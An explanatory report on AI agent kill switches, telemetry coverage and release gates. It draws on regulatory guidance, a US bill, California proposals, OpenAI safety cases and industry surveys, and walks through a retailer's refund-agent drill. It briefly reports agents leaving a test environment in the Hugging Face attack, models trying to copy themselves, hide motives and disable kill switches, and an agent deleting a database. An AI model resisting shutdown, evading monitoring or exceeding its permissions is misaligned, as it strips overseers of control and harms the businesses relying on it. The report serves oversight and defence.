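The agencies recommend that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task. They also want organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and to test the response teams regularly. They set no limit on how long a stop may take. A team could follow this advice by talking through its procedures, without using the kill switch under load.

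The Australian Signals Directorate goes further than the AI Act on logging. It recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, and a unified audit log of exchanges between agents. It also says that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should review any request to delete them.

In one of the guidance's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. In another, an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the audit entries look legitimate. Full telemetry coverage would trace each payment to the right agent and run, but would not show that an attacker had approved it.

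The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require a person's approval where an error would have serious consequences. The retailer would have to decide whether refunds are low-risk enough to issue without supervision, since each mistake is small but the workers can repeat it quickly.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, also published a summary in May. According to Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the NCSC advised that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

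The NCSC published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The intended readers include designers and operators in organisations of every size, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*.

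The August advice is more explicit about a kill switch. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that organisations should keep an emergency shutdown capability so that they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. They should also log and audit agents' activity and make each action attributable to a system or user. "Rapidly" could mean 5 seconds or 5 minutes, so the retailer still has to work out its own limit.

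### Proposals for American model developers

In the United States, the main proposals put the duty on companies that build the most powerful models. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). However, the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered its part in the attack.

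That draft of the bill covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power. A company has duties only if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The retailer buys access to a model and doesn't sell one, so the bill would not require the retailer to have a kill switch.

The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue a rule on shutdowns within 90 days of its becoming law. Developers would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The Secretary could order any of these steps after a serious incident, and a developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

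The draft doesn't require a test before an emergency or set a time limit for the stop. Its phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to three duties that follow an order: preserving the model and its telemetry, notifying users, and confirming that the developer has carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry or an inspection, which would be too late to catch a faulty switch before it failed.

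The draft also requires developers to preserve telemetry but doesn't require them to collect it. The department would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, which could include a test and a minimum level of logging.

The definition of an incident leaves another gap. It includes sabotage of a shutdown, hiding an action from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, but it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered it. The department could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming includes a controlled environment, and the agents had left it.

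California is reconsidering whether to require kill switches. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order asking officials and outside experts to study the idea again. They had until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not require any company to install one.

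Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the resulting recommendations. Developers would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down. They would also have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days.

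The reliability of a demonstration depends on who judges it. At a state hearing, Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, said auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

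Even if a developer's demonstration succeeded, the retailer would still need to run its own drill, because work that a refund worker has already started can continue after the model stops.

### Objections to a mandate

Newsom's reason for the 2024 veto is still one of the better arguments against a general mandate. According to R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction*, he objected to applying strict standards to even a model's most basic functions, regardless of its use or risk. The federal bill partly addresses this objection: it exempts smaller developers and would have the Secretary consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities. But its main thresholds depend on a developer's revenue and computing costs, so a model that mostly writes advertisements could be covered while a small company's payment agent would not.

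*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google criticised SB 1047 for "technically infeasible requirements". A full shutdown may indeed be impossible for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, because the developer can't reach copies on other people's machines. A law can limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, but the remaining copies would then have no switch unless the organisations running them provide one.

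Another difficulty is that models may resist being switched off. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that they have already tried copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. This is a reason not to rely on a switch that the model can reach, and a good reason for the law to require tests. It is a weaker argument against the mandate itself, since a company with no shutdown method prepared would be in a worse position.

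An order to stop a model would also affect every business that depends on it, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 did. The federal bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and developers to notify users where practicable. The retailer's best protection is probably the practice its clerks got in its own drill, since a notice that arrives with the shutdown gives it no time to prepare.

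Supporters of the bill argue that the market has not solved the problem. One notes in *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. Another claims there that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. This is plausible, but the supporter gives no evidence, and if it were clearly true, companies would have less need of a mandate.

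Omitting a time limit is easier to defend than omitting a test. Knight lost $10,000 in less than a tenth of a second, on average, while the retailer takes 125 seconds to lose as much. A single legal limit would be far too long for Knight or needlessly strict for the retailer. A law could instead require each organisation to calculate and record its own limit, then show by testing that its switch meets it. Of these texts, the EU's trading rules come closest to this.

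| Text and whom it addresses | Must a stop exist? | Must someone test it? | Within a stated time? | Must someone log activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules: firms that trade by algorithm | Yes | Yes, in yearly reviews and continuity tests | "Immediately"; alerts within 5 seconds | Yes; five years for high-frequency traders |
| EU AI Act: providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes, through general testing before release | No | Yes; at least six months |
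| Australian Signals Directorate and partners: organisations that build or run agents | Recommended | Recommended for incident response | No | Recommended, with independent checks |
| NCSC interim advice, as reported by CIR Magazine: designers and operators of agent systems | Recommended | No test reported | "Rapidly" | Recommended |
| U.S. Congress, AI Kill Switch Act (bill): largest model developers | Yes, if passed | No | No | Only a duty to preserve telemetry after an order |
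| Governor of California, November proposals: model developers | Yes, if enacted | Yes, through verification | "Immediate" on a state order | Incident reports within 48 hours |

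## Deciding whether to promote

The retailer now knows how much of its workers' activity appears in telemetry and how long a stop takes on each path. It should judge coverage first, because a stop time measured from incomplete records is only a lower bound. If telemetry shows a refund 52 seconds after the stop command, the stop has missed its 35-second limit, however many entries are missing. But if the last recorded refund came at 22 seconds and one path logs nothing, the retailer can't tell whether the stop met the limit.

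If nobody can determine a test's result, it has to count as a failure. Otherwise, worse records would make the test easier to pass, and a team that logged nothing would never fail. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts likewise treats an unresolved alert as a real one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many jobs involving the company's Astra model also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

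This rule will hold back some agents whose switches work. The retailer's clerks may have to approve refunds for a few more weeks, but that costs less than a fleet of agents that loses $80 a second and doesn't stop.

The payment service's ledger can give a reliable stop time for refunds even when telemetry is incomplete. Missing telemetry should still block the promotion, because the operator needs telemetry during an incident to find out which worker is at fault. A program that logs nothing may also write to systems whose records nobody has checked.

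### A release record for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer wants its workers to issue refunds without a clerk's approval. The team sends 29 marked test actions down each path and runs 59 stops under load, with a limit of 35 seconds.

| Path | Marked actions found in telemetry | Slowest of 59 stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | 29 of 29 | 16 seconds | Pass |
| Scripts that workers start | 29 of 29 | 14 seconds | Pass |
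| Queue to the payout agent | 29 of 29 | 19 seconds | Pass |
| Batch file | 29 of 29 | 22 seconds | Pass |
| Six other paths to the payment service | 29 of 29 on each | 18 seconds | Pass |
| Notes in the customer database | 29 of 29 | 33 seconds | Pass |
| E-mails to customers | 29 of 29 | 31 seconds | Pass |
| Retry program | 0 of 29 | 94 seconds | Fail |
| Outside agent | 29 of 29 | Cannot be determined | Fail |

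The ledger shows that the retry program sent a refund 94 seconds after the command, although telemetry alone suggests that the slowest path took 33 seconds. The outside agent sent nothing in the hour the team watched, but its cancelled task still had the status "working", so a refund could arrive later.

The rest of the record reads:

- Limit: 35 seconds for the stop, after 90 seconds for detection and decision. In the alert test, detection and decision took 74 seconds.
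- Who can stop the agent: Helen Marsh by day and Peter Novak at night. Each sent a stop by hand during the drills.
- Decision: not promoted. Clerks continue to approve every refund.
- Repairs: the retry program must log each refund with its worker and run, and check for a stop before sending. The outside agent loses its access to refunds until its provider can confirm that a task has ended.
- Retest: 29 marked refunds through the retry program, then 59 new stops across all paths.

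The record lists people by name because nobody can tell from a team name whom to call. Responsibility is often unsettled. In a survey by the security company 1Password, cited in Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys*, 65% of respondents thought the wrong person was accountable for harm an agent causes. Marsh and Novak also need permission to halt the fleet without asking a manager first.

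The team could reasonably give the retry program a longer limit so that it doesn't hold up the release, because the program sends little money. Even when one refund in five needs a retry, it sends only 0.4 refunds a second, or about $1,500 in 94 seconds. But the team has to set the longer limit before the retest, and only once the program logs its work, because the possible loss depends on how many refunds are waiting for a retry, which nobody can currently see.

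### Moving a change into production

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends releasing a change to an agent's behaviour to 5–10% of traffic first and widening the release only when the quality measurements look good. This applies to new prompts and tool permissions as well as code. AWS warns that teams often skip the staged release for a prompt because no code has changed.

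If something goes wrong, AWS wants a person or an alarm to start an automated rollback that restores a good version in under five minutes. Teams should rehearse the rollback every quarter. It should return to a version the team has explicitly marked as good, since the previous version may be only an hour old. If the retailer released a faulty prompt on Monday and another on Tuesday, going back one version would bring back Monday's fault.

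Five minutes is much longer than the retailer's 35 seconds, but it can be enough while few customers have the new version. If every refund from that version is wrong, the retailer loses $4 a second at 5% of traffic, or $1,200 in five minutes, compared with $24,000 at full traffic. Adding 90 seconds for detection and decision, the retailer stays within its $10,000 budget until the new version handles about 32% of traffic, after which it needs a faster stop.

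AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* describes an automated release process that blocks a promotion when certain measurements miss a threshold. These include how often the agent completes its task, makes things up and chooses the right tool. The retailer can add stop time and coverage to these measurements, and can follow AWS's advice to trigger a rollback on purpose while testing the release process.

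A threshold can be loose enough to let bad versions through or tight enough to block useful work. AWS suggests starting at the agent's current performance and tightening the thresholds as its record improves. That approach is sensible for accuracy but wrong for a stop limit, which has to be based on the damage the agent can do. If the retailer had set the limit at the retry program's current 94 seconds, the program would have passed.

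AWS publishes maturity levels that give a rough idea of how well a team has prepared. Teams at level 1 have no instructions for the worst emergencies, and teams at level 2 have written some for their most important processes. Teams at level 3 run tabletop exercises, teams at level 4 run full drills, and teams at level 5 continuously assess their readiness with measured drills. The retailer's 59 timed stops involve more measurement than level 4, but they count as level 5 practice only if the team keeps running them. The levels describe a team's habits rather than the speed of its switch, so even a level 5 team could have a switch that takes 94 seconds.

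### Giving an agent more authority

An agent can also gain authority while its code stays the same. Google's scale of autonomy, from L0 to L4, sets different conditions for each step. At L1, software investigates a problem, but a person approves and carries out the fix. Reaching L1 mostly requires that the tools exist and people use them. To move to L2, engineers need more confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way for it to carry them out.

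Papapanagiotou and colleagues regard the step from L2 to L3 as critical because at L3 people no longer approve each action. They require sustained success on real incidents for which experts have confirmed the right answer. An answer counts only if it is exact, so "roll back" is wrong unless it names the right program and version. L4 also requires an agent to handle new problems that take several steps, and to change its plan when a fix fails.

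The refund promotion is from L2 to L3. By the same standard, a worker's decision would count as correct only if it matched the order, amount and recipient an experienced clerk would have chosen.

Google also requires that any system an agent operates support a dry run, a mode that predicts the result of an action without carrying it out. If the payment service offered one, a worker could submit a refund and see who would receive how much. The retailer could run a day's 172,800 refunds this way and compare a sample with clerks' decisions. However, a dry run can't test the kill switch, because there are no effects to stop.

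Agents' actions must also be "highly interruptible", but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't specify how quickly a stop must take effect. An agent could therefore meet every published condition for L3 with a stop that takes ten minutes, so the retailer has to set its own limit.

An agent's authority can also drop automatically. If Google's control software detects unusual risk when an L3 agent asks to act, the software treats the request as L2 and sends it to a person for approval. The retailer could do this whenever the payment service starts failing and retries increase. Refunds would continue only if enough clerks were available to approve them. At two refunds a second and ten seconds per approval, that would take 20 clerks working without a break.

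### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar decision for training its most capable models. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good results. OpenAI wants to be able to make a safety case before and during such a run. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, and is already used in aviation and nuclear power.

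According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the argument would cover how developers train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. For containment, OpenAI recommends using models from its own training runs to attack the environments that hold them. For monitoring, it recommends transcripts that nobody can alter, and an alert that calls a staff member and automatically pauses the run. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve.

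OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to make for AI because each new level of ability brings new complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his objections is that an attempt to do harm should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. For the retailer, this would mean investigating a worker that tried to use a revoked key, even though the payment service refused the key.

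The September guidelines did not cover the use of models after training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to outside customers.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, with added safeguards. About three weeks later, Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. A decision to continue therefore has to be open to revision.

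A safety case would show the retailer which claims the decision depends on. The claim that workers can't lose more than $10,000 in an incident depends on three others: that the list of paths is complete, that every path stops within 35 seconds, and that staff detect the problem and decide within 90 seconds. The drills support the claim about stopping. The 74-second result from the alert test supports the claim about detection, but only for mistakes that break a rule. Other mistakes may go unnoticed for hours, so the retailer would need a cap on refunds for those.

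### When a result expires

A passed test applies to the system as it was on that day, so the retailer should retest after any change that could affect the stop or the records.

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It may add a path or a sink | Coverage and stop tests for that tool |
| New credential | Work may continue under a key that the stop doesn't revoke | Attempts to use every key after a stop |
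| New model | It may request actions in parallel more often | Stops while an approval is open |
| New queue or longer retry delay | Work may outlast the old watching period | Stop tests with a longer watch |
| New flag setting, such as a polling interval | The stop may reach every worker later | All stop tests |
| Three months without any of these | Suppliers may have changed their systems, and staff may have left | One full drill, with the stop sent by hand |

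The fixed period covers changes that the retailer doesn't know about. If a supplier's update breaks the switch at a random moment, a quarterly drill would find the fault about 45 days later on average. A weekly automated stop in staging would find it in three or four days, provided staging had received the same update.

People forget to report changes, so the release software should check for them. AWS recommends labelling everything in a release with the identifier of the process that built it. The retailer could store these identifiers in its release record, along with the current tools, keys, model and settings. If any of them no longer matched the live system, the software would mark the result as expired and block the next promotion.

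### Whether staged release is enough

Many engineers would question the need for these tests if a new version starts with 5% of customers. At $4 a second, the retailer would take almost 42 minutes to lose $10,000, and real customers reveal problems that no test covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports the second point. When a few employees began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

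But OpenAI could respond only because it noticed the failures and could withdraw the model. A staged release needs both telemetry and a way to stop the new version. At 5% of traffic, a new version of the refund agent would issue 8,640 refunds a day, and about 52 of them would go through the retry program. None of those 52 would appear on the dashboard, so the team could see no problems and extend the release to everyone.

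A small share of traffic can still cause a large loss. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with one request. A fault can also stay hidden throughout a gradual release, as the one behind Google's June 2025 outage did.

Staged release gives the operator more time, so the retailer can accept a slower stop while few customers are affected. The retailer should still test both telemetry coverage and the stop before the first stage, and before each wider stage it should check that the stop is fast enough for the additional traffic.

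### Keeping teams from bypassing the gate

A gate can also fail because it takes too long. If the retailer made ten changes a day and ran 59 stops for each, it would need about 50 hours of drills a day. Developers would soon start claiming that their changes were exempt. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect ordinary gradual releases to become a bottleneck at Google as AI multiplies the number of code changes, and they recommend automated checks that can keep up. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's stricter security standards significantly delayed research, and its monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

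The retailer can keep most of the benefit by matching the checks to the possible damage. A worker that only reads orders can't lose money directly, so a coverage test and a check of its permissions may be enough. If a worker can send $5 vouchers and the supplier enforces a limit of 100 a day, it can lose at most $500 a day, so a few stops are enough. A worker that issues refunds unsupervised justifies the full 59 stops. No number of successful stops would be enough for a worker that could delete the customer database. The retailer should require approval before that action or remove the permission.

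Routine changes to the refund agent also need less than the full test. If a developer rewrites the greeting in a customer e-mail, software can send one marked action down every path and run a single stop, which takes about five minutes. That would reveal a switch that no longer works at all, but probably not one that is late once in every 20 stops. A change to the switch itself would still need all 59 stops.

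Sometimes a team can't wait for the test, for example when it has to fix a security flaw at midnight. The retailer could let Marsh or Novak approve an untested release for 24 hours on 5% of traffic. The software would then restore the last approved version unless the new one had passed. An official exception leaves a record that a secret one wouldn't. If half of all releases use the exception, the test is probably too slow or the limits are wrong.

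### How many organisations can stop an agent

Most figures on readiness come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in the second quarter of 2026, mostly at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Thirty percent reported a kill switch, which Kiteworks defines as a formal, documented ability to end an agent's operations on demand, and 21% had an automated way to terminate a misbehaving agent. Among organisations with AI in production, 23% had never tested their ability to terminate an agent.

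The 21% figure changed meaning as it spread. The survey report describes the other 79% only as having no automated mechanism, so they could include a company that regularly tests a manual switch. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) described them as organisations without a "tested" kill switch. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* repeated this and added that the switch had to work in real time.

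Kiteworks also claims that the gap has widened. In its previous survey, published in December 2025, 40% of 225 respondents had a kill switch, but the sample was different. The fall to 30% or 21% may reflect differences in who answered and how they understood the question. Kiteworks sells software for controlling the data that AI systems can reach, so it benefits when the gap looks large.

Organizations also seem poorly prepared to detect problems. In a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents, while 44% had little or no confidence.

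All these answers are self-reported, and one contradiction in the Kiteworks survey suggests they may be too favourable. Thirty-three percent of organisations said they sent logs of AI systems' data access to a central security system, but only 29% said they produced such logs. Kiteworks acknowledges the inconsistency and suggests some respondents described a policy or an intention. Some of the 30% who reported a kill switch may have done the same.
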